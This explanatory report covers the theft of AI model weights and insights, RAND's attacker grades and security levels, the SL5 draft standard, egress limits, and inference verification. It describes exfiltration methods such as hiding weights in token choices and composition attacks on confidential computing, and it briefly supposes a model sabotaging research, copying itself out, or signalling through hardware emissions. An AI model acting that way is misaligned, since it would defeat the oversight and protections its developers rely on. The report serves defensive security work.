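# Protecting AI technology from theft and copying, and how fast a rival state could turn it into a weapon

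## What there is to steal, and what a thief still needs

Stealing AI technology means taking the models, methods or equipment behind an AI system without permission. The worry was at first commercial, that one company's trade secrets would end up in another's product. RAND, an American research organisation, argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that national security may also come to depend on preventing such theft, because some future models could do serious harm in the wrong hands. Most of the public evidence concerns suspected Chinese theft from American developers, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Beijing rejects the accusation that its companies have copied American models unfairly, as Shepard and Eastland reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*.

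A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists of a very long list of numbers and a fairly short program that combines them. During training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text through the program and adjusts the numbers until the output is good. The finished numbers are called the weights. Running the trained model to get answers is called inference, and anyone who has the weights and enough computers can do it without the developer's help or knowledge.

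OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access to the answers. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, according to Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Guarding a copy of a published model is pointless because anyone can download another, so the closed models are the ones worth stealing.

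### What each kind of loss is worth

Nearly all the expensive work of building a model goes into producing its weights. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief who copies the weights avoids that cost, along with the data collection and research, and according to RAND needs only two more things.

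A thief who has the weights still needs compute and the architecture. Compute means chips and the power to run them. RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), or about 750 words. At that price, GPT-4's training budget would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The architecture is the plan for how the weights fit together. It is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights.

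The half-cent figure assumes good hardware, so it is somewhat low for a state short of chips. Even so, making a model costs vastly more than using one. The developer's monitoring runs on the developer's servers, so nobody is watching what the thief asks the stolen model to do. But the stolen file stays only as good as it was on the day of the theft, and it contains no instructions for building the next model.

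Those instructions are the algorithmic insights, which RAND defines as the techniques and design know-how that drive AI progress. They are much harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which extends the work on weights to know-how, notes that insights sit in source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's memories, and that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them. It lists 44 ways of getting at insights, against 38 for weights. A rival who gets hold of an insight still has to find the chips and data and do the training, but the insight may improve every model the rival builds afterwards. Defense One (2026) similarly describes the general appeal of stolen American AI research as closing a technological gap without the cost and time of doing the work.

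A rival can also benefit from a model without breaking in. A paid account or somebody else's login lets a user run the model on the owner's machines, though the owner can watch, refuse requests and close the account. The user still keeps the answers. With enough of them, a developer can train a second model to gain some of the first one's abilities, which is known as distillation. This takes chips and engineers, and the quality of the imitation is uncertain.

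Chips and the machines that make them contain no model, but a state that acquires chips can train its own models and run anyone's, including stolen ones. A state that learns to build the machines no longer depends on foreign sellers for chips. American export controls have restricted China's access to the most advanced chips for years. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) explains that this is part of why Chinese companies learned to build models cheaply on weaker hardware.

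Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (nearly a synonym for weights). Stored at one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. A hypothetical American company with a closed model of the same size helps to keep three words apart.

Theft is copying the 2.8-terabyte file itself. The copy contains the same numbers as the original, so it behaves identically. Replication is when a rival company trains its own model until it behaves much like the American one. The rival's file contains different numbers, so the two models may match on every published test and still differ on a task nobody tested. Mass production is running thousands of copies at once, which either a thief or a replicator could do. Duplicating the file costs almost nothing, but every running copy needs its own chips. If each copy occupies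 sixteen chips, a thousand copies occupy sixteen thousand. A state that steals the file but has few chips can therefore use very little of the capability.

### From a file to a weapon

Having a model and using it in a military operation are separated by a good deal of work. It divides into five steps.

1. Obtain: the state gets a complete and usable model, whether by stealing it, building it or downloading it.
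2. Run: its engineers get the model working on their own hardware, with answers as good as the maker's customers would get.
3. Adapt: they fit the model to a military task, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software or sorting reconnaissance images. This can mean further training, connecting the model to other software, or removing its habit of refusing harmful requests.
4. Put into service: an actual unit uses it in actual operations, after whatever testing, approval and training its commanders insist on.
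5. Run at scale: the state runs as many copies as the task calls for, for as long as it needs them.

The time to use starts when step 1 is complete and, for a first use, ends with step 4. Step 5 takes additional time. Catch-up time is how long a rival needs to build an equally capable model without ever having the original weights. When people argue publicly about "how far behind" China is, they usually mean catch-up time, but they then use it to draw conclusions about weapons. Those conclusions can be wrong by years in either direction.

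Suppose an American company finishes a new model in month 0 and China needs eight months to build its equal. A small Chinese hacking unit and a Chinese army staff that plans supply and movement both want the American model. All the figures in the table are invented.

| | Hacking unit | Army planning staff |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain, by theft | 2 months | 2 months |
| Run | 1 month | 1 month |
| Adapt | 1 month | 6 months |
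| Put into service | 1 month | 24 months |
| Run at scale | 3 months | 12 months |
| Time to use (run, adapt, put into service) | 3 months | 31 months |
| Catch-up time | 8 months | 8 months |

The time to use is almost two years longer than the catch-up time for the army staff, but five months shorter for the hackers.

Catching up would take eight months and stealing takes two, so the theft saves both users six months. For the hackers, first use comes in month 5 instead of month 11, which cuts the wait by more than half. The army staff gets its system in month 33 instead of month 39, a saving of about 15 per cent, and by then the stolen model is badly out of date. If China's own laboratories have stayed eight months behind throughout, in month 33 they can build a model as good as the Americans had in month 25.

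So a theft matters most where catching up is slow and putting a model into service is quick. The invented eight months is close to a real estimate, at least for hacking. Hedlin reports that in July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities. That estimate covers only hacking and only models that anyone can download, so it is a rough guide to what Chinese laboratories can do in private.

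The weakest point in the example is its assumption that the steps happen one after another. An army could spend two years building its planning system around a downloadable model, testing it and training staff on it, and then swap in a stolen model in a few weeks. Much of the time to use would have passed before the theft. How far a state can prepare in this way probably matters more than any single number in the table.

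### Who might try

RAND grades attackers by the resources behind an operation, on a scale of operational capacity from OC1 to OC5. OC1 covers amateurs, and OC2 covers professionals who attack whatever easy targets they find. OC3 covers criminal syndicates, terrorists and insiders such as disgruntled employees. OC4 is the standard work of a leading state's hacking services. OC5 is what those services can do when a target has top priority and a dedicated team tailors its research to one organisation. Each grade includes all the abilities of the grades below it. Because the grade applies to the operation, a great power that attempts a theft with little effort may rate no higher than a criminal gang. RAND also sets five security levels for developers, one for each grade of attacker.

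RAND's team interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies about 38 ways of getting at weights, to find out what each grade can do. The methods range from guessing passwords and bribery to armed break-ins and military takeover. Some use cheap equipment, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into. The resulting scores, from 1 to 5, show how likely a single operation is to succeed at a given attack against an average technology company with only basic protection. Eight of the 38 were rated probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that is safe from criminals may therefore have done nothing about those eight.

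The scores are less certain than they look. The experts largely agreed about the weaker attackers but disagreed a good deal about states, where agreement would be most useful. Each score also describes a single attempt, and states can make many. If each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be about 65 per cent. RAND thinks its assessments are, if anything, too low. It also warns against judging an attack by its price. Buying or developing a tool to break into the Chrome browser might cost $500,000, but a state that already has one can use it on the next target for very little.

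### The public record of stolen weights

Even so, very few cases of stolen or leaked models are known. RAND counted one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The two were a language model from Meta, which appeared online in 2023, and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Nobody has publicly tied either leak to a foreign state. Known thefts of weights were still few in the autumn of 2026, when *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of a Reuters story by Alper, contrasted them with the many reports of Chinese companies distilling American models.

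The public record offers little reassurance, because it is consistent with either no thefts by states or several. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-grade state attacks they knew of had never become public, and attackers of this kind often stay inside a network for years before anyone notices. A state that had stolen a model for its hackers would also have no reason to offer it to customers, since its maker might then recognise it.

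In April 2026 the Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. According to a summary published by Senator Jim Banks (2026), they asked how the companies detect Chinese espionage and manage insiders, and whether they can stop Chinese actors from stealing their models. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) quoted a question to Amazon about how many Chinese nationals it employs and how many have privileged access to weights. According to a Taiwanese newspaper report, *中共間諜多招竊取AI技術 美國會促9大AI企業交代防北京滲透措施* (盧, 2026), the senators compared the loss of weights to the theft of a finished product rather than a blueprint, and set a deadline of 20 May for written answers. None of those answers appears to have become public.

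In letters dated 30 September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at their model weights, and for details of their defences. Alper, who saw the letters, reported Khanna's argument that a single theft by China could wipe out the American lead, and that one by a hostile non-state group could endanger humanity. The first claim is too strong, because the lead also includes the chips to run the model and the know-how to build its successor, which would still be in American hands.

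The companies and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters, and no reply to Khanna appears to have been published by the start of December. As a member of the minority, he could not compel one. That changes on 3 January 2027, when the Democrats take control of both chambers and gain the power to subpoena (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

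## A security standard meant to stop the strongest states

Khanna asked the AI companies to describe their defences, but a list of defences means little without knowing which attackers it would stop. RAND attempted to work this out by defining five security levels, each listing the minimum measures a company would need against a corresponding grade of attacker. A company has to meet all the lower levels before it can claim a higher one.

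RAND based the lists on its 38 methods of attack. These fall into nine groups, only four of which are ordinary hacking. Each measure belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it counters. Strength in one group does not make up for weakness in another; good passwords, for example, don't stop a bribed engineer.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
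|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Login with a second factor, regular software updates, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets (OC2) | Weights only on servers, a log of every sensitive action, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of defence |
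| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states (OC4) | Confidential computing, egress limits enforced by hardware, occasional tests of employees' integrity, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by leading states (OC5) | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

Independent layers are defences that an attacker has to defeat separately. If each of eight layers had a 50 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, all eight would fail in one of every 256 attempts on average. In practice the failures may well be connected. For example, one system administrator may look after five of the layers, so an attacker who bribes that person gets through all five.

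The aims become more modest at the higher levels. RAND defines an SL4 system as one that "can likely thwart" its attackers, and an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of those it faces. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that companies would probably need help from the national security community to get there. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Given this disagreement, the SL5 list is best read as an informed guess.

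### Where the companies stand

In a May 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most of the leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3 (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). She thought a few of the most advanced might have begun on SL4 and some others were much further behind. Thiergart leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with the leading companies on their security. The estimates were her own judgment, because the companies did not state their levels publicly.

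Some of them may not have reached even SL2. Thiergart mentioned that researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops, and SL2 requires a company to keep them only on servers. SL2 does not address insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks for a company at that level. So a company that had only just reached SL2 would have had little protection against a disgruntled employee, let alone a state.

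The companies have had time to improve since then. Their own safety policies also promised stronger security for more dangerous models, although RAND noted in 2024 that those policies had not yet turned the promise into concrete measures. Moving from SL2 to SL3 mostly takes discipline and money, but SL5 requires new buildings, a different way of working and chips with features that were not on sale in early 2026.

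### The attacker and the target

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) sets out what the task force thinks a company would have to build. About 100 specialists took part, including security engineers from leading AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. Those who agreed to be named include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. They do not necessarily endorse the whole document.

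The document, version 0.1, is deliberately incomplete. It takes a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and adds only the requirements that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. A company that met every requirement in it would still fall short of SL5. The task force wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to.

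The attacker is an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of anything publicly known, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Over four years, the full budget would be $250,000 per person per year, spent largely on salaries and equipment. In addition to this budget, the operation can use the state's existing infrastructure and the access the state has built up over decades.

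Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company that is close to automating its own AI research. Such a company would earn more by using its best model for internal research than by serving customers with it. That assumption makes a much stricter design possible. RAND had assumed that customers would need constant online access, so it exempted models in commercial use from full isolation even at SL5. The 2026 design has no publicly accessible parts. A company could presumably still sell weaker models from ordinary servers, but it would have to stop selling its best one, at least from inside the protected network.

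Besides model weights, the design protects research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, the data that goes into the models, and their answers, which a rival could use for distillation. Thiergart and colleagues add that a model might try to sabotage research or copy itself to an outside system. Many of the same defences would help against this, but draft 0.1 contains no measures aimed specifically at it.

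### A network inside a network

The outer part of the design is the SL5 Network, where the company develops, trains and uses its protected models. It is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. This is meant to stop hackers abroad who use stolen passwords or unknown software flaws.

An air gap is far from complete protection, and getting into air-gapped networks is one of RAND's 38 attack methods. New data and code still have to come in, and an attacker can hide something in them. Poisoned training data can train hidden bad behavior into a model, and carefully written text can mislead a model that reads it. Under the draft, everything from outside therefore waits in a separate staging area until software has screened it, and people review what the software flags.

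The screening is a weak point. A state that cannot reach the network can still try to get the company to carry the attack in itself, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. They list this as one of their three main open questions and want companies to fund research on better detectors, but nobody knows whether that research will succeed.

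The SL5 Network contains one or more weight enclaves. Any machine that works directly with the protected weights, whether for training, inference or studying a model's internals, has to be in an enclave. Only code that has passed testing and carries a valid cryptographic signature can run there. Researchers can't type commands directly into an enclave, so they have to write code outside it, have the code tested and signed, and then send it in. An intruder who has taken over a researcher's computer would have to follow the same procedure.

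Most research does not have to happen inside the enclave, which makes this less of a burden. AI models design experiments and run them on confined machines in the outer network, where the rules on untested code are looser. The models' weights stay in the enclave, and only requests and results cross the boundary.

Because of those crossings, the enclave is not strictly air-gapped, although Thiergart and colleagues call it that. Requests go in and answers come out, so a thief always has at least one open path to exploit. The draft therefore adds an egress limit built into the hardware, which is supposed to hold even if every other defence has failed and nobody has noticed the theft. The draft does not specify the size of the limit.

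The SL5 Network can span several sites, such as a data centre in a remote area and an office in San Francisco. The company must install at least two encryptors in a row, from different suppliers, on every long-distance link. Someone tapping the cable then has to break both. If an attacker had an independent 10 per cent chance of breaking each one, the chance of breaking both would be 1 per cent.

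The two chances may not be independent, though. A state with a billion dollars can target both suppliers, and the two products may contain the same component. The NSA certifies stronger encryptors, but only the government and its contractors can get them. Another of the three open questions is whether anyone can secure such links against a leading state.

### Rooms, staff and suppliers

Computers give off faint radio signals and draw uneven amounts of power, and a well-equipped eavesdropper can sometimes reconstruct data from either. The draft therefore calls for building to the American rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Such rooms have a continuous barrier of walls, floor and ceiling, normally no windows, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Radio shielding and separate power equipment keep the signals in. People enter through two interlocking doors, so that nobody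 can slip in behind a colleague.

Racks that hold protected models need a second layer of shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, over a wide range of frequencies. Thiergart and colleagues also consider the unusual risk that an advanced model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send messages out.

All this applies to any room with a terminal on the SL5 Network, including the San Francisco office. Thiergart argued in her talk that AI companies could hardly persuade their best engineers to move to the desert to live beside a data centre. Remote offices avoid that problem, but they require building a secure facility in the middle of a city. Under the draft, the company's security chief or site security manager certifies the facility. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether that offers real assurance compared with government approval.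 It is a good question, because the certifying officer works for the company that wants to open the building.

To guard against bribery, blackmail and planted job applicants, the draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary employees to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a long questionnaire modelled on the government's form for security clearances. The company also interviews candidates for the top two levels and their references. It checks people again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Employees at SenL-3 and above must report foreign contacts, and those at SenL-5 face restrictions on what they do after they leave.

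Vetting will miss some people, so operations on the weights or on the keys that protect them need approval from two people, at least one of them a custodian. If one authorised person in a hundred would cooperate with a foreign service, two people picked at random would both cooperate only one time in ten thousand. The pairing has to be random, or at least change often, because two accomplices who can choose their shifts will choose the same one.

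The rule on entering rooms looks harder to follow. Two authorised people must be present in a secure room at all times, and only SenL-5 staff may be there without an escort. Every terminal on the SL5 Network is in such a room. If a company had 30 custodians and 400 other people who needed the network, each custodian would have to escort about 13 colleagues all day. The company could instead give hundreds of people the highest clearance, but that clearance would then no longer be limited to a small group.

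The experts RAND interviewed had a similar disagreement. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless companies brought the number of people with access down to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A later version of the standard could separate permission to be in a room from permission to handle the weights. As written, the rule would probably be one of the first that a company asked to relax.

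An attack may also start before the equipment arrives. The draft calls for checks on suppliers and their subcontractors, tests for counterfeits, and physical inspection of critical parts, including by X-ray. Someone who alters an AI chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other defence.

Before accepting a delivery, a company must test a sample of the chips to see whether their security features work. Suppose it buys 100,000 chips, an attacker has altered ten of them, and the company tests 1,000. Even if the test detects every altered chip in the sample, the chance of finding at least one is under 10 per cent. Sampling is therefore good for finding a faulty batch but poor for catching an attacker who alters only a few chips. Thiergart acknowledged that replacing foreign suppliers altogether would take longer than the industry has.

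### Confidential computing

Companies can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but a normal computer has to decrypt them before it can use them. AI chips, or accelerators, take their instructions from a host, an ordinary computer with a main processor and an operating system. An intruder who controls the host can usually read the accelerator's memory, and so can get around the encryption by waiting until the weights are in use.

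Confidential computing moves decryption inside the accelerator, where the host cannot access the decrypted data. The SL5 draft calls for a form that works roughly as follows.

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. The key serves as the chip's identity, and the host cannot read it.
2. When the chip starts up, it checks that its firmware, the basic software that runs the chip, carries the manufacturer's signature. It also records exactly what it has loaded.
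3. The chip signs this record with a protected key and sends it to the system that holds the key to the weights. This step is attestation.
4. That system compares the record with a list of approved configurations. If they match, it releases the key to the weights to that chip.
5. The weights pass through the host in encrypted form. The chip blocks the host from the relevant part of its memory and only then decrypts them.
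6. The chip encrypts its results before it gives the host access again.

A large model runs on many chips, so the chips have to check each other's identity in the same way. They also have to encrypt the data they send each other, so that someone who taps a cable inside the data centre can't read it.

Attestation proves that a genuine chip has started with particular software in a particular configuration, which is much more than a company can normally know about a remote machine. It does not prove that the software is harmless, because an approved program with a flaw still passes the check. The proof also depends on the manufacturer having kept its own keys safe.

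Even flawless programs can be dangerous in combination. One approved operation might copy a block of memory, and another might put a block of memory into the results, both for legitimate reasons. A host could send out the weights by running the first operation on them and passing the copy to the second. Thiergart and colleagues found no protection against such composition attacks in current products.

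They see two possible remedies. One is for the chip to accept operations only in an approved order, which a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does through the chip's firmware. The other is to merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that those cannot leak anything, alone or together. The second remedy would not need a chip maker's help, but it would make more work for the company's programmers. It is still unsettled whether either remedy is practical for everything researchers do with a model, especially studying its internals.

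NVIDIA's Blackwell chips already offer a form of confidential computing, but Thiergart and colleagues explain that it is not enough. It relies on a protected area in the host's main processor both to keep the host out of memory and to check the code. A flaw in that processor could expose the weights even if the NVIDIA chip worked perfectly. The draft requires the accelerator to enforce the separation itself, whatever the host does.

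Commercial confidential computing also isn't designed to stop physical attacks. That is reasonable if the likely intruder is a remote hacker, but a state may be able to place someone next to the machine, and data has to be readable while the chip is computing with it. The draft therefore calls for tamper protection around the computing cores and memory, possibly including a mechanism that erases the data if someone interferes with the chip. Until such chips exist, physical protection has to come from the guards, the double doors and the two-person rule.

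The slowdown from these measures probably depends on how much data has to cross a protected boundary. When a model answers questions, the weights can be loaded once and stay in the chips' memory, and the questions and answers are tiny by comparison. Training is harder because the chips constantly exchange large amounts of data and would have to encrypt and decrypt every exchange.

The longest delay is in the hardware, because these features take years to develop and chip makers have to include them before they finalise a design. In mid-2024 RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the strategic next step for protecting weights, though it was not yet ready for production use. In 2026 Thiergart and colleagues still could not say whether suitable chips would be available in time.

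### Training at more than one site

Each weight enclave has to be in a single building complex, and no network cable may connect one enclave directly to another. Anything larger than the egress limit allows has to travel on encrypted drives. This is a big obstacle for a company that wants to train one model at several data centres.

When several sites train a model together, each calculates changes to the model's weights, and the sites then combine their results. Uncompressed, one set of changes is about as large as the model. For the 2.8-terabyte model in the earlier example, a courier who delivered one set a day would move about 32 megabytes a second on average, as fast as a good broadband connection. But the long wait between deliveries is a problem. If the sites would otherwise combine their results once a minute, a daily delivery replaces 1,440 exchanges with one.

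Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that daily deliveries might work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. Each site could generate attempts for many hours between deliveries, but it would be using an increasingly outdated version of the model, which would probably make learning less efficient. The couriers would also become targets, although a stolen drive would be of little use without the key.

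A company could avoid the problem by training everything at one site, but that site would need enough electricity for the whole project, and a saboteur would have only one place to attack. Sabotage matters here because the draft is also meant to keep the company's systems running. Thiergart and colleagues invite other ideas, along with evidence on whether encrypted links could safely carry the traffic after all.

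### Can a company vet its own staff?

The main remaining question in the draft is whether private vetting is good enough. A company can use only information that private employers may lawfully obtain, and it cannot check applicants against intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues call their five-level system the strongest approximation of government clearance that a private company can manage. They also say that companies may need government help to meet the standard their threat model requires.

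State law also hinders vetting in California, where most of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that a California employer who commissions an outside background report must tell the candidate what it will cover, get written permission and allow the candidate to ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence. A spy who applied for a job could find out how much the investigators knew.

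In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with AI companies that wanted them, which could include help with vetting staff. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information to itself and send the company only a recommendation. This would be much better than private vetting if the agencies can do it fast enough, but Thiergart had called ordinary American clearance procedures too slow for the AI industry.

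The industry also depends heavily on people who could not easily get a conventional clearance. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of the leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 had been born or educated abroad. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could access two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it shut off the models worldwide, including for its own foreign employees. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June.

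Just Security argues for judging people by their contacts and conduct instead of their passports, with closer checks for those who can do more damage. That seems right for most jobs. Nationality still matters because a government can pressure relatives who live under its control, but a review of a person's foreign ties would catch much of that risk. A check on conduct would also cover an American citizen with gambling debts, whom a nationality rule would let through.

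Government vetting also has limits. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches, so a company with full access to government vetting would still need the two-person rule.

### Is SL5 attainable, and by when?

One version of the optimists' goal is an 80 to 90 per cent chance that a Chinese operation would fail to steal the weights within two years, even if the operation ranked among the three most important cyberattacks of the year. Sceptics reply that no set of measures can protect a file to that standard while people are using it every day. They add that RAND's list leaves out some standard espionage techniques.

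The sceptics also doubt that companies would accept the isolation and the restrictions on suppliers. They say that when security specialists tell an organisation that only one expensive measure will work, it tends to choose something cheaper and treat the two as equivalent. The draft already shows traces of this, since it accepts private vetting in place of government clearance and lets companies certify their own buildings. Thiergart and colleagues are open about both compromises, but a company under commercial pressure may be less open.

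The technical half of the dispute is hard to settle from public evidence, because states keep their best operations secret. But even if the optimists are right that a company has an 85 per cent chance of holding out for two years, a rival state needs to succeed against only one of the companies with models of similar quality. If there were three such companies, the chance that all of them would hold out would be 61 per cent.

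Partial protection is still worth having. A rival has to use its own models, which may be some months behind, until one of its attacks succeeds. If a company forces a state to spend years and a billion dollars on one target, the state also has fewer people and tools to use against others. Companies could therefore have good reason to build most of SL5 even if the sceptics are right that it will never reliably stop a determined state.

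The date is a bigger worry. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028, and a January 2026 statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself. If either forecast is right, the models that most need SL5 could arrive before the protection does. The heads of both companies have an interest in sounding optimistic about their technology, so the forecasts may be too early. But a security plan has little margin for error if it depends on AI progressing more slowly than its developers expect.

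According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading AI companies. Nevo, who worked on the original RAND study, proposes a national effort to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo also expects AI models to make less well-funded attackers more dangerous. By 2029 a criminal group might be able to carry out attacks that only a state could manage in 2024, and companies that had planned to stop at SL3 would then need some of the higher levels as well.

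## Limiting and checking what a model's servers send out

Under the SL5 draft, a company keeps its best model off the public network. A company that sells access to its model can't do that, because its servers have to send answers to customers, and a hacker who controls the servers can send data out over the same connection. The company can limit how much data leaves and check what is sent, but it can't close the connection without giving up its customers.

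### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data a model's servers can send out. It slows the theft of the weights because they are far larger than the answers customers receive. A 500-word answer takes up about 3 kilobytes, so the 2.8-terabyte file from the earlier example is as big as about 930 million answers. Over a connection of 100 gigabits a second, a thief could copy the file in under four minutes. If customers need 300 gigabytes of answers a day and the company caps outgoing traffic at that amount, copying the file would take more than nine days, even if the thief used the whole allowance and customers got nothing.

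A cap on outgoing data has to cover all the servers together. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a thief who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If the weights total 2.8 terabytes, each server sends out 280 megabytes, which a per-server limit might well allow.

How low a company can set the cap depends on what it sells. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, consider a thief who collects a 3.6-terabyte model through 200,000 customer accounts, with a tenth of the data in each answer secretly carrying weights. Under their assumptions about average customer use, the theft would take about 16 years if the service sends only text. It would take about four months if each customer also gets one image a day, and six days if they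 get half an hour of speech as well. With half an hour of video, it would take less than four hours. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from the systems that produce the images, sound and video, so that the machines holding the weights only need to send text.

Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary egress controls, or limits on outgoing data, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They belong to ASL-3, the third level of the company's safety scale, and Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes them as one of more than 100 security measures. If the company's systems detect an unusual amount of outgoing data, they can block it. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out unnoticed, even after taking over much of the company's network. Setting the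 limits also forced the company to find out where its data was going.

Anthropic intended the ASL-3 measures mainly for attackers without state backing. Its policy, as quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, covers state programmes only if they use broad, untargeted techniques, and excludes insiders recruited by a state. Egress limits also don't stop someone from physically removing a drive, and the post infers from public announcements that Anthropic's weights sit in ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres, where Anthropic probably cannot check who has had physical access to the machines.

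In February 2026, Anthropic promised in its Frontier Safety Roadmap to keep its protections at least as rigorous as they were then. The company does not appear to have published the size of its egress limits. Withholding the figure is understandable, since a thief could use it for planning, but without it outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

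A simple filter could easily catch a thief who sent the weights as long strings of numbers, because customers rarely ask for such output. A careful thief would instead hide the weights in normal-looking text, a technique called steganography.

A language model writes one token at a time. For each one, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the answer so far is "For lunch I had", and the model gives "soup" a probability of 60 per cent, "salad" 30 per cent and "pasta" 10 per cent. The software generates a random number between 0 and 1. It picks "soup" if the number is up to 0.60, "salad" if it is between 0.60 and 0.90, and "pasta" if it is higher.

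A hacker who controls the server can ignore the random number that would normally pick the word, and write "soup" to send a 0 or "salad" to send a 1. An accomplice with a customer account reads the answer and recovers the data. Both words are normal, so a filter that looks for strange text won't flag either one.

### Replaying the answers

Rinberg and colleagues propose to catch this with inference verification, which checks the random numbers. Computers usually calculate these numbers from a starting value, the seed, so anyone who has the seed can calculate them again. If the seed gives 0.72 at the position after "had", an honest server has to write "salad".

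1. A gateway outside the model's servers records every question and answer, along with the seed and the exact version of the model.
2. A separate, trusted server picks some of these records at random and runs the same model on them.
3. At each position, the trusted server uses the recorded seed to work out which token an honest server would have written, and compares it with the token the customer got.
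4. The company's security staff investigate if there are too many mismatches, or mismatches of the wrong kind.

The trusted server already has the complete answer, so it can check all the tokens at once instead of regenerating the text one token at a time. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that checking text uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently than generating it does, and more so for long texts.

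The company can check a random sample of answers rather than all of them. If 1 per cent of answers carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. For a service that sends ten million answers a day, the larger sample is about one answer in 800.

Uncompromised servers also produce mismatches. Computers round their numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different results, and a busy server changes the order as it groups its work differently from one moment to the next. A tiny change in the probabilities makes no difference when the random number is 0.72, but it could change the chosen word from "salad" to "soup" when the number is 0.6001.

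To see how common this is, Rinberg and colleagues sent the same question to OpenAI's 4o-mini model 1,000 times with the same seed. They arranged the answers as a tree that branches wherever two answers diverge. About 95 per cent of the points in the tree had only one continuation, and nearly all the others had two. On a smaller model that they ran themselves, 99.8 per cent of the points had only one.

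The check therefore has to accept any token that a small rounding difference could have produced, and a thief can hide data in the choice among accepted tokens. The thief can send nothing at a position where the check would accept only one token, one bit where it would accept two, and two bits where it would accept four. Adding up these bits over a whole text gives the most data a thief can send undetected. This limit applies to any code the thief might invent, so it is much stronger evidence than a test against a few known attacks.

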